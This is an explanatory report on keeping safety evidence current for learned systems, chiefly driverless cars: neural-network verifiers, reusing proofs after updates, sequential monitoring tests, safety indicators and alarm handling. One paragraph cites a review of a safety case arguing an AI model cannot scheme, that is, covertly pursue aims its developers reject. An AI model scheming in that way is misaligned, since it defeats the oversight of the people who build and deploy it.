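Most verifiers use branch-and-bound, which calculates bounds on the network's output and splits the problem when those bounds are too loose. For example, engineers might want to prove that the output of a toy network never exceeds 3. The network takes two inputs between −1 and 1, calculates their sum and their difference, and adds the two results.

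1. The sum and the difference can each be as high as 2, so the output is at most 4. This limit is too loose. The true maximum is 2, because the second input cancels out, but the quick calculation treats the sum and the difference as unrelated.
2. The verifier splits the problem at zero on the first input. When that input is negative, the sum and the difference are each at most 1, so the output is at most 2 and this half is finished. When it is positive, the limit is still 4.
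3. The verifier splits the positive half at zero on the second input. In each part, either the sum or the difference is at most 1 and the other is at most 2. The output is therefore at most 3, which completes the proof.

In real networks, verifiers also split on individual neurons. A common type of neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged, so the verifier can treat the two cases separately. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the search ends when the verifier proves every part or finds a counterexample in one of them. Each split can double the number of parts, so in the worst case the work grows exponentially and the verifier runs out of time without an answer.

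### How large the proofs have become

An annual competition tracks progress in verifying neural networks. In 2025, 8 teams took part, with 25 sets of problems, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers allowed at most six hours for each set and ran every tool on a single rented machine. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, because using a verifier that sometimes "proves" false statements is worse than having no verifier.

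The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits for thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor, whose memory is a major constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the network's weights between two processors, which cut peak memory use by 34–39% on wide networks. With this method they obtained a complete proof for a large image classifier from the 2024 competition, trained on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of tiny pictures in 100 categories. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) tests a new verifier on handwritten digits and on tiny pictures like those in CIFAR-100, and still describes a trade-off between handling large networks and always reaching an answer.

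These are proofs about networks of useful size, but they are far from a proof about driving. A robustness proof for one photograph of a pedestrian does not cover the next photograph. It also does not cover the same person at dusk, because dusk changes the pixels by far more than the proof's small limit.

The network in the proof also differs slightly from the one in the car, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their numbers. In earlier competitions, the judges allowed for this with a tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another found a counterexample that the rules also accepted. The 2026 rules removed the tolerance on inputs and kept a tiny one on outputs. A counterexample that needed the output tolerance still earned full points but could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close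 to a limit can still depend on how a particular computer runs the network.

A wrong specification is a more serious problem. If a pedestrian detector's training labels left out wheelchair users, engineers could prove that small changes to a picture of a man in a wheelchair never alter the detector's answer, even though that answer is wrongly "no pedestrian". Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers on certification in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* and noted that a learned system can do what its developers trained it to do but not what they intended. Littlewood and Strigini had made the general point in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that this description may be inaccurate.

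Proofs are therefore most useful for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds.

### Reusing a proof after an update

A safety proof covers only one version of a network and one set of inputs. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) asked how much of the proof engineers can keep when either changes. Their simplest rule uses the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input.

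Suppose a network steers a car by choosing a point ahead on a scale from 0 to 1, and any output between 0.10 and 0.90 keeps the car in its lane. Engineers have proved that the output stays between 0.40 and 0.60 for every input in the range they considered, which leaves a margin of 0.30 on each side. The network's sensitivity is at most 4, meaning that its output changes by at most four times the change in its input. The car then meets inputs slightly outside the range covered by the proof.

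- If every new input is within 0.05 of an old one, the output can move by at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. This is less than 0.30, so the proof still holds.
- If the new inputs can be 0.10 away, the output could move by 4 × 0.10 = 0.40. This is more than 0.30, so the old proof no longer covers the car.

The proof fails at any distance above 0.30/4 = 0.075. The car may still be safe beyond that, because sensitivity is a worst-case figure, but finding out takes more work.

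The rule is weaker for networks with many inputs, and a network that takes camera images has far more than 1,000. If 1,000 inputs can each move by 0.05, the straight-line distance from the old range can reach 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.6, and the possible change in output is over 6.

Cheng and Yan offer a more precise method for such cases. The original proof records a range for every layer. When the inputs widen, engineers check whether the values after the first two layers still fit inside the recorded range. If so, the rest of the proof applies unchanged. In one of their examples, the recorded range for a neuron was 0 to 12, and a rough calculation suggested that wider inputs could raise its value to 12.4. An exact calculation gave a maximum of 6.2, so the proof still held.

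Retraining is harder because every layer may change. Engineers then have to check that each new layer still maps its old input range into its old output range. They can check all the layers at the same time, and if one fails, they can widen its output range and see whether a later layer brings the values back within the old limits. In the worst case, they can't reuse any of the earlier verification.

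Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car that used a camera to follow a track. Re-verifying the network for a wider range of inputs took 0.2% to 5% of the original verification time. Re-verifying it after retraining took 4% to 38%, counting only the slowest of several checks that could run in parallel. The properties held in every case.

These savings are impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers retrained the network only slightly and kept its image-processing layers fixed. They also left those layers out of the proof, because the verification tools of 2020 could not handle them. The proof therefore started from the numbers those layers extracted from the camera images, and would not have revealed that the layers had missed something on the track.

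### Reusing the search

Other researchers reuse information from the verifier's search instead of the proof itself. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts verifying the new network with the splits that worked for the old one. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores combinations of neuron states that earlier searches ruled out, so that later searches can skip them.

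A faster search makes frequent updates more practical, but the old result still lapses when the weights change. Starting from the old splits lets engineers obtain a new result with less computation. If the verifier then finds a counterexample, the new network is unsafe, even if the old one was safe.

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a way to reuse a proof after a network is updated. Engineers replace each weight with a range and prove the property for every network whose weights lie within those ranges. An update that stays inside them needs no new proof. Like a predetermined change control plan, this method defines the permitted changes in advance, but their limits come from a mathematical proof. The ranges must be narrow enough for the proof to succeed, and ordinary retraining may move some weights outside them.

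### When old miles count for new software

Engineers can rerun simulated tests after every update, and can sometimes reuse an earlier proof. Road miles are the hardest evidence to replace. A company with a good driving record will want to keep counting it after an update, but a critic can reply, as Koopman did about Waymo's record, that other versions of the system drove most of those miles.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse it can make a program. They report that engineers on some large systems eventually reach a stage where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

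Zhao and colleagues calculated how far an old version's driving record can support a safety claim about a new version. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to satisfy the assessor in their earlier example. Version B then replaces it, and the assessor has some confidence that B is no deadlier than A. The table shows how many miles B must drive without a death to support the same claim. The middle column gives the result of their formula when there are no old miles.

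| Confidence that B is no deadlier than A | Miles B needs if A has no record | Miles B needs after A's 69 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 80% | 194 million | 170 million |

If the assessor is 99% confident that version B is at least as safe as version A, each mile driven by A reduces the miles B needs by nearly nine-tenths of a mile. At 80% confidence, the reduction is only about a third of a mile, and B needs more than twice as many miles as A did. This is because the assessor began with 90% confidence that A had met its safety goal. The 20% doubt about the update adds to the original 10%, so in the worst case the assessor has only 70% confidence that B meets the goal.

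One way to become 99% confident that an update did no harm is to look at the company's earlier updates. Littlewood and Strigini apply a standard formula to development methods. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, and with no other information, the expected chance that the next attempt will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Three harmless updates would therefore justify 80% confidence in the next one, but 99% would take 98 in a row. Someone would also have to know that each earlier update was harmless, including for rare deaths, which is the same problem as for the new update.

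The design of a system can help justify reusing old evidence after an update. If the update changes only the route planner and leaves a separate emergency-braking system untouched, old evidence about the braking system still counts as long as the new routes do not expose it to different dangers. Littlewood and Strigini would trust gradual improvement only where engineers understand how the parts affect one another. That understanding is hard to get when a single large network is retrained, since the same weights may help to detect both cyclists and school buses.

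Engineers must also be clear about what has changed. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that a chatbot service includes its instructions, filters and search tools as well as its model. It recommends that any reliability claim name the changes that require a new assessment. By that standard, a driverless car that keeps the same neural network but gets a new camera is a new version.

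Earlier evidence may not fully apply after a change of surroundings, even if the software stays fixed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a car that had driven through a winter and was about to drive through a summer in the same city. Hazardous conditions made up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so they assumed 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced about 120 summer ones. Additional winter driving helped less and less because it could not resolve whether the seasons were comparable. They left software updates for later work.

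Miles driven before an update should count for less than miles driven after it, and the company should have to justify how much less for each safety claim. The old miles may still be good evidence of how the system drives on motorways but useless as evidence of how it responds to school buses. Counting all of them or none of them is simpler, but either rule will be badly wrong for some updates.

Companies could find out by experiment how much to rely on earlier test results after an update. Before each update, engineers would write down which results they expected to survive, then rerun the entire test suite and publish how many of their predictions were wrong. If they were right about nearly all of a hundred real updates, regulators could reasonably let them rerun only the tests whose results they expected to change. If updates often broke results that seemed unrelated to the change, every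 new version would need the full set of tests. To learn whether proofs survive updates, researchers would have to repeat Cheng and Yan's experiment on a complete camera-to-steering network, with the kind of retraining that companies do.

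## Whether monitoring can detect a lapsed result before harm

Rerunning tests after an update cannot reveal changes in the surroundings, such as the arrival of hire scooters. Someone has to look for those changes, or their effects, while the cars are driving.

A company can monitor assumptions (whether the car is still within its operating domain), behaviour (whether it keeps a safe distance) or outcomes (whether injury crashes are becoming more frequent). Checks on assumptions can give the earliest warning, but many of their alarms concern harmless changes. Crash counts measure harm directly, but only after someone has been hurt.

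### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

SMIRK's second network rejects images it cannot reconstruct well, which is a common way to check assumptions. Engineers set the rejection threshold above the network's errors on familiar images. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, tried the same method for the US Navy on small images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to reproduce digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, then measured its errors on digits rotated further.

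The error grew as the digits were rotated further from the training range. But a separate network trained to read digits in that range still read every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, and its accuracy fell to 22% only at 90 to 120 degrees. A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar image would have raised many alarms about images the network could read.

Detectors also miss unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) notes that many of them only measure whether an input produces unusual internal values or low confidence in a network trained on familiar data. A network that never learned to tell a fallen motorcycle from a shadow may produce ordinary values for the motorcycle. Engineers can't simply tune the same detector to predict the model's mistakes as well, because methods optimised for recognising unfamiliar inputs generally do worse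 at predicting failures, according to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026).

Researchers often score these detectors by setting the threshold to catch 95% of abnormal cases and counting how many normal cases are also flagged. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that a useless detector flags about 95% of the normal cases too. Suppose a much better detector flags 5% of them, and one image in 1,000 is abnormal. In 100,000 images, it would flag 95 abnormal ones and 4,995 normal ones, so fewer than one alarm in 50 would be real. Engineers can make the system wait for several flags in a row before reacting, but a car may need to react sooner.

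### Checking behaviour and falling back

Detecting a problem doesn't by itself make a vehicle safe. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* treats exits from the operating domain as inevitable in an open environment, so its safety case for trucks must also show that detecting an exit leads to a safe manoeuvre.

One approach is to pair a runtime monitor with a simple fallback controller. The monitor is software that checks during operation whether an assumption or safety condition holds. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and its fallback controller can brake at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds.

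1. Engineers calculate the stopping distance: 15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 6) ≈ 22 m.
2. Many times a second, the monitor compares the distance to the obstacle with 22 m plus a margin.
3. The learned controller drives as long as the distance is greater.
4. When it isn't, the fallback controller brakes. The learned controller takes over again only under conditions that the engineers fixed beforehand.

The monitor must raise the alarm while the fallback can still prevent the harm. If the engineers had set the limit at 15 m, the monitor could detect every violation and the car would still hit the obstacle at 9 m/s.

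Recent evaluations often don't measure this. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests monitors for robots and counts an alarm as early if it comes before the shortest successful attempt at the same task would have ended. On one set of simulated tasks, a monitor that kept learning gave an early alarm in 48% of failing attempts, compared with 39% for a fixed monitor. Some of those alarms may have come too late for the robot to recover. The learning monitor raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful attempts in ordinary conditions, but in 19% to 37% when several kinds of drift occurred together. (Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs or in how they relate to outcomes.)

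The monitor's detection rate also depended on which attempts the researchers used to adjust its threshold. On one set of tasks, adjusting it only after successful attempts let the monitor flag 94% of failing attempts by their end. The monitor flagged only 29% when the researchers adjusted the threshold after every attempt, because a threshold that adapts to failures soon stops flagging them.

False alarms matter because each one interrupts the car. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week at 25 mph spends 160,000 hours on the road. If its monitors run ten checks a second and raise one false alarm per million checks, the fleet will make about 5,800 needless stops a week. Stopping in a motorway lane, for instance, can itself be dangerous. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research in which the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the car stopped affected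 safety after a fault. A driverless car also has nobody on board to take over. Rueß (2022) observes in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that safety engineering usually relies on a human operator as the last resort, as with an aircraft's autopilot.

The monitor may also fail at the same time as the system it checks. Suppose the car's main software misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters. But if one in ten of the main software's misses also disables the monitor, perhaps because both use the same camera, both miss the pedestrian about once in 9,000 encounters. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) proves that something similar can happen when a detector relies on the system's own predictions. If those predictions change too little when the system's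 actions change, the detector can accept an action even though the prediction is badly wrong.

Measuring the distance with radar would remove some of this dependence. Engineers would still have to test how often the two fail together, since multiplying their separate failure rates assumes that the failures are independent.

### A test that engineers can read at any time

Checking outcomes repeatedly with an ordinary statistical test makes false alarms more likely. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if engineers look at the result once, on a date they chose beforehand, but a much higher chance if they look every day and stop at the first alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) applied such a test after every new observation to sequences of scores for AI-written answers and summaries in which nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the sequences in one data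 set and 67% in the other.

A sequential test avoids this, and betting gives a simple way to build one. Suppose a detector normally misses 10% of pedestrians. The software starts with an imaginary stake of 1. For each pedestrian, it multiplies the stake by 1.9 if the detector missed the person and by 0.9 if it didn't. The bet is fair as long as the miss rate is 10%:

0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1

While the miss rate stays at 10%, the bet is fair, so the stake has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often engineers check it. If the miss rate doubles to 20%, the stake tends to grow by about 4.5% per pedestrian and typically reaches 20 after about 70 pedestrians.

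Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used bounds of this kind to design a test for harmful changes:

1. Engineers choose a measure of error and a tolerance, such as a rise of five percentage points.
2. Using labelled cases from before release, they calculate an upper limit on the original error rate.
3. As labelled cases arrive from operation, they calculate a lower limit on the current error rate, with a method that stays valid at every moment.
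4. They raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

If no harmful change occurs, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a level the engineers set in advance. In one simulation, 1,000 pre-release cases left about 2.5 percentage points of uncertainty about the original error rate. With a tolerance of five points, the engineers would therefore need evidence that the error rate had risen about 7.5 points above the rate they had measured.

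The test also raises no alarm over harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of digits in several ways. Shifting the digits within the image was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye, but it was the only one that consistently worsened the network's performance by more than the tolerance.

When the error rate can vary over time, the test tracks its average since monitoring began, so a long good record can delay an alarm. If a detector misses 10% of pedestrians for 100 weeks and then starts missing 30%, the average takes another 33 weeks to pass 15%, even with perfect data. Later methods, such as the one in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), test the current error rate instead. Engineers can also start a new test at every observation and stop when any of them raises an alarm. A false alarm will then come eventually, but they can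 control the average time until it does.

These guarantees have held up well in experiments. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026), the false-alarm rate stayed below its limit in all 148 cases that had no violation. Fast detection is harder to guarantee. According to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay varies inversely with the size of the increase in error, so small increases take longest to detect.

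### When the right answer is missing

All of these tests depend on identifying the system's errors. A car can check some of its predictions against what happens next. If it predicted that a cyclist would turn left, it can observe a few seconds later whether the cyclist did. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses the errors found this way as its monitoring signal. But if the car never detected the cyclist, its log may contain no prediction to check.

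One solution is to have people label a few cases and another model label the rest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the human labels to correct the labelling model's systematic errors. They tested this on images that gradually became noisier, with one human label for every 15 unlabelled images. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test that used only the human labels raised one at about step 800. The method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which uses no labels, raised no alarm during the experiment.

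The extra labels therefore reduced the delay from about 200 steps to 160, which still leaves the system worse than permitted for a long time. Any method must wait for a label to arrive before using it, but late labels need not cause false alarms. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of about 2% under seven patterns of delay, against a limit of 5%.

A model that grades another model can also change. If a supplier silently updates it, engineers may mistake stricter grading for a decline in their own product. Li suggests keeping a fixed set of human-labeled examples and regularly rescoring them with the current grader. The product cannot affect those scores, so a change in them suggests that the grader has changed.

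With 200 such examples and one regrading for every five items in the stream, this method detected a real change of grading model in 60 of 60 runs on one data set and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 examples and one regrading for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each data set. In another test, which simulated a shift to harsher grading, using the smaller set of examples led to the wrong diagnosis in most runs because the alarm about the product came long before the alarm about the grader. A carmaker that uses a model to find missed pedestrians in its driving logs would need a similar set of recordings labelled by people.

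Monitoring can detect a change without labels, but the change may be an improvement. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared AI-drafted doctors' notes and the doctors' edits from the 60 days before a known update to the AI system with those from the 60 days after. Monitors that learned what to look for as data arrived detected the update much faster than monitors with a fixed measure. Yet many of the doctors reported that the new notes were better organised and contained less unnecessary information. Test results for the old version had lapsed and the alarm was correct, but it did not show whether patients were worse off.

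### How long a fleet takes to show a doubling

Suppose a driverless fleet covers 4 million miles a week and has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a rate in the range of published driverless-car data. It will average about 2.7 injury crashes a week. If the rate doubles, the fleet will average about 21 injury crashes over four weeks instead of 11. A company that raises an alarm at 17 or more injury crashes in four weeks has less than a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 86% chance of detecting the doubling.

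Now suppose the fleet has 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles. These crashes are 67 times rarer, so the same test takes 67 times as long.

| | Injury crashes | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rate per million miles | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Expected number in the fleet | 2.7 a week | One every 25 weeks |
| Expected number after a doubling | 5.4 a week | One every 12.5 weeks |
| Time for an 86% chance of detection | 4 weeks | 268 weeks, or about 5 years |

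By the end of those five years, the doubling would have caused about 11 additional serious-injury crashes. A betting test is slightly faster. If it started on the day the rate doubled and was designed to detect exactly a doubling, it would detect the change in about three weeks on average using injury crashes and four years using serious-injury crashes. In practice, nobody knows which day the rate doubled, so the company must keep opening new bets and needs a higher threshold to avoid frequent false alarms. A company that updates its cars every month would also never collect five years of data on one version.

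A fault that affects only one situation is even harder to detect in the total crash rate. Suppose it doubles the crash rate in a situation that accounts for 1% of injury crashes. The total rises by only 1%, and even with 4 million miles a week, a test of the total would need more than 400 years to detect the rise. Li observed the same problem on a small scale. A single monitor for all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic did so with the same number of expensive gradings. However, each separate monitor has less data, and a company that runs a hundred of them must set stricter thresholds to keep false alarms down.

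### Indicators that come before harm

Serious injuries are too rare to give timely warning, so companies need to measure something more common that precedes them. UL 4600, the safety standard that Koopman helped write, calls for safety performance indicators. Each is a measured quantity tied to one claim in a safety case, with a threshold beyond which the claim is in doubt. Leading indicators, such as missed detections, can change before anyone is hurt, while lagging indicators count accidents and other outcomes.

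If the fleet braked hard 100 times per million miles, it would do so about 400 times a week, and monitoring would detect a doubling in less than five hours. But the cars might not have become more dangerous. The company might have entered a city where other drivers cut in more often, and its cars might be responding well. Hard braking can also become rarer because an update makes the cars brake too gently to avoid a collision.

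A company therefore has to show that its indicator predicts harm, which it could do by comparing changes in the indicator with later injury rates across many software versions and cities. The fleet in the example would have about 35 injury crashes a quarter, with random variation of about 17%. That is enough data to test whether injuries rise substantially when the indicator doubles, but not to detect a 10% increase in injuries in one quarter.

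The same fleet would have only about one serious-injury crash every two quarters, so the company would have to validate its indicator against injuries in general and assume that serious injuries follow the same pattern. That assumption would fail if an update caused fewer low-speed bumps but more high-speed collisions. The company could check the assumption by combining data from many fleets, though their cars and software would differ.

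### Revising the safety case

Once an indicator has a link to harm, engineers need a rule for how each reading affects the safety case. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, worked out such a rule with colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *r* observations in favour and *s* against:

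belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

The researchers' example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then increased the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data.

During operation, the software updates this opinion after every ten camera frames:

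1. It counts a frame as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance.
2. It forms an opinion about the indicator. With three violations in ten frames, belief is 7/12, disbelief 3/12 and uncertainty 2/12.
3. It combines this with the existing opinion about the detector, which reduces the uncertainty.
4. It applies a penalty that moves some belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of a violation.

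The penalty makes the rule respond quickly to violations. Without it, adding seven successes and three failures to the original counts would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. Herd and Heinemann wanted any violation to reduce confidence at once and good behaviour to restore it gradually.

When the rule was tested in a driving simulator, belief in the claim dropped after the detector missed several cones, probably because they hid one another, and then recovered slowly. Belief rose during a stretch without violations, and a short drive at night left much of the uncertainty in place. However, the simulator supplied the true position of every cone, which a real car would not have. The method also treats each group of ten frames as independent, although successive groups usually show the same cones.

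The choice of indicator is a bigger problem. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never count as violating the threshold. The software would count each frame as a success and raise the confidence assigned to a claim based on a 96% detection rate. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning. An engineer could fix this threshold by lowering it, but the example shows that a monitor can add confidence to a claim that is already false.

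*CUBICS*, an August 2026 paper from the same institute, describes a method that estimates the failure rate separately for each situation, such as rain at night. If the software assigns an 80% probability to fog, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 of a miss in clear weather. In a simulation of eight situations with known failure rates, the estimates moved close to the true rates over 5,000 rounds.

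The researchers then tested it on a detector for people in street images. The detector found 65% of people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The estimated rate for those conditions was 25%, with high uncertainty because there were so few cases. The overall rate doesn't show this drop. An engineer could respond by keeping the car off the road in those conditions or by collecting more images in them.

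This method responds slowly to drift because it gives old evidence as much weight as new. On clear days, the detector found 2,758 of 4,242 people, or 65%. If the true detection rate then fell to 40%, the estimate would still be about 60% after another 1,000 people. Giving recent cases more weight would help, but would leave even less evidence about fog. The number of situations also grows quickly, since ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations. A fleet would rarely meet most of them, and the method gives no estimate for a danger that nobody listed.

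The cone method's penalty makes it useful as an alarm, but its belief score does not estimate how often the detector works. The situation-by-situation estimates are easier to interpret and better for deciding where a system may operate. Neither experiment tested whether the score falls before injuries occur.

### Evidence that would settle whether monitoring is fast enough

Whether monitoring is fast enough depends on how much harm occurs before someone acts:

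additional harm = increase in the rate of harm × time until the danger ends

In the fleet whose serious-injury rate doubled, the increase is 0.04 crashes a week. The expected additional harm would be 0.04 serious-injury crashes if an indicator led the company to fix the problem within a week, and about eight if the company took four years. These times include both the monitor's delay and the company's response.

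*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that operators minimise the average time to detection and document how many false and missed alarms they will tolerate. That average can mislead because it leaves out lapses that nobody detects. Companies could instead publish a record of every lapse they later discovered, with the dates it began, first triggered an alarm and first led to an injury. For the Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, this record would show whether the company's own indicators had changed before the public complained.

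Independent testers could also introduce faults without telling the monitoring team. They might degrade a camera feed or remove a type of vehicle from the training data, then run the altered software in simulation or alongside the real system without letting it control the car. If the team detected all 59 of 59 faults in time, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for similar faults would be about 5%. The testers should choose faults that the monitor's designers had not prepared for, including some that affect both the monitor and the system at once.

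If companies detected most real and deliberately introduced faults before the expected harm passed a limit fixed in advance, regulators would have good grounds for making permission depend partly on monitoring. If the first alarm was usually a crash, regulators would have to rely on stronger evidence before release and narrower operating domains. Even a very good record of detecting gradual drift would be little evidence that monitoring can catch a fault that kills someone the first time it appears. Counting events across the fleet cannot prevent that death, so the car itself has to detect the danger early enough to stop.

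## What continuous verification requires of an organisation

A lapse can continue after someone detects it. After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis found a risk of more, yet airlines kept flying the aircraft until the second. An organisation that wants to let a system operate only while current evidence supports it has to decide in advance who will receive an alarm and what they may do about it.

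### One alarm from detection to closure

The Continuous Assurance Framework of Abeywickrama and colleagues gives a sequence for handling an alarm. Their nuclear inspection robot patrols four stops to measure radiation and has to keep out of no-go zones. It has no learned components yet, so suppose its makers add a neural network that works out the robot's position from camera images. Suppose also that the safety case claims that at least 95% of patrols avoid every no-go zone. If the robot has a chance *p* of straying into a zone on each of four moves, the claim holds as long as:

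(1 − *p*)⁴ ≥ 0.95, so *p* ≤ 1.27%

The engineers round this down to 1.2% and enter it in a register of assumptions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The robot strays into a no-go zone on at most 1.2% of moves |
| Claim that depends on it | At least 95% of patrols avoid every no-go zone |
| Owner | The lead navigation engineer |
| Alarm | Nine or more strays in 300 moves |
| Consequence | The robot patrols only by remote control |
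| Who can lift the restriction | The site's safety manager |

A robot exactly at the 1.2% limit would set off this alarm in about 1% of 300-move blocks. Now the site's operator moves some storage containers, the network recognises less of what it sees, and the robot strays nine times in 300 moves. At that rate only about 89% of patrols would avoid the zones. Under the framework, the engineers would then handle the alarm like this:

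1. The alarm reopens the claim. An identifier links the two, so nobody has to search the safety case for the part that the alarm concerns.
2. Engineers collect the monitor's logs, any incident reports, the reopened claims and a record of changes to the system.
3. They sort the affected claims. The no-go claim is invalid. A claim that the battery will last a whole patrol is uncertain, because a lost robot drives further. A claim that the robot stops in dangerous radiation is still valid, because a separate module with fixed rules controls stopping.
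4. They decide whether to renew each claim by proof, simulation or manual review. They set priorities by importance for safety and by cost, which they estimated when they built the safety case.
5. Once new evidence supports a claim, they close it, raise its version number and restore or adjust the monitor's threshold.

Sorting the claims is the hardest step for many learned systems. It was easy here only because the stopping module doesn't use the network. Some driverless cars now use a single model for the whole task, from camera images to steering. Japan told a UN working group in October 2026 that such designs make the root cause of an accident hard to find, according to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs. Engineers who can't tell which claims a change affects have to treat all of them as uncertain. This is safe but takes a lot of work, and Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey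 that found existing analyses already tend to be too pessimistic.

Engineers also do much of the bookkeeping by hand. The researchers' tool handles results from only one of their two verification programs, so engineers have to link results from the other themselves. They also add the tags that connect claims to monitors. If someone forgets a tag, an alarm from the monitor won't reopen the claim.

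With a good safety case, the engineers would have found the problem before the robot strayed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument by Google DeepMind that an AI model was not capable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers would reject. It recommends that a safety case define its validity boundaries (the versions, uses and capability levels it covers) and its re-evaluation triggers (conditions, written down in advance, that require a safety claim to be checked again). If the robot's safety case had been valid only for the original layout of the site, moving the containers would have triggered a check that day, provided the people who moved them knew they had to tell the engineers.

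### Restricting the system and finding a way back

The framework has a place to record a mitigation, but the organisation must decide who can order one. The register above makes restriction automatic and gives someone outside the navigation team the power to lift it. Restricting a system should be easier than lifting the restriction, because the engineers who built the network have the strongest reasons to believe that an alarm is false.

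The restricted state must itself be safe. In the highest radiation, the robot in the example stops where it is and waits for someone to fetch it, possibly from a hot spot. Elsewhere in their paper, Abeywickrama and colleagues call this response "immediate withdrawal", which could suggest that the robot drives away. In a real safety case, that ambiguity could mislead whoever plans the retrieval.

Going back to an earlier version, as software teams often do when a problem appears, helps only if the new version caused the problem. The robot's previous network would perform just as badly with the moved containers. Going back also restores any faults that the update repaired. Even when an update is to blame, the old version may no longer work with the current sensors or maps, and its verification results may have lapsed. A team therefore has to rehearse going back and keep the old version's verification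 results up to date.

Some operators cannot go back to an earlier version of a model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many applications depend on models that other companies maintain and may change without notice. Such an operator needs a contract that guarantees access to the old version, or a way to operate without the model.

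Finally, someone has to check that the repair worked. Simulated patrols can justify putting the retrained robot back to work under supervision, but they only predict how it will behave on the site. The engineers would need about 250 moves without a stray to show with 95% confidence that the robot strays on at most 1.2% of moves. A robot that now strayed on only 0.5% of moves would pass this test 29% of the time, so they should plan a longer trial that allows for a few strays. Closing an alarm as soon as the new software is installed skips this check and could miss a failed repair. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company issued its fix.

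### What the rules compel after release

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, under a written monitoring plan. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for some incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate the incident and tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A company that wants to replace faulty software quickly should therefore keep an exact copy of the faulty version.

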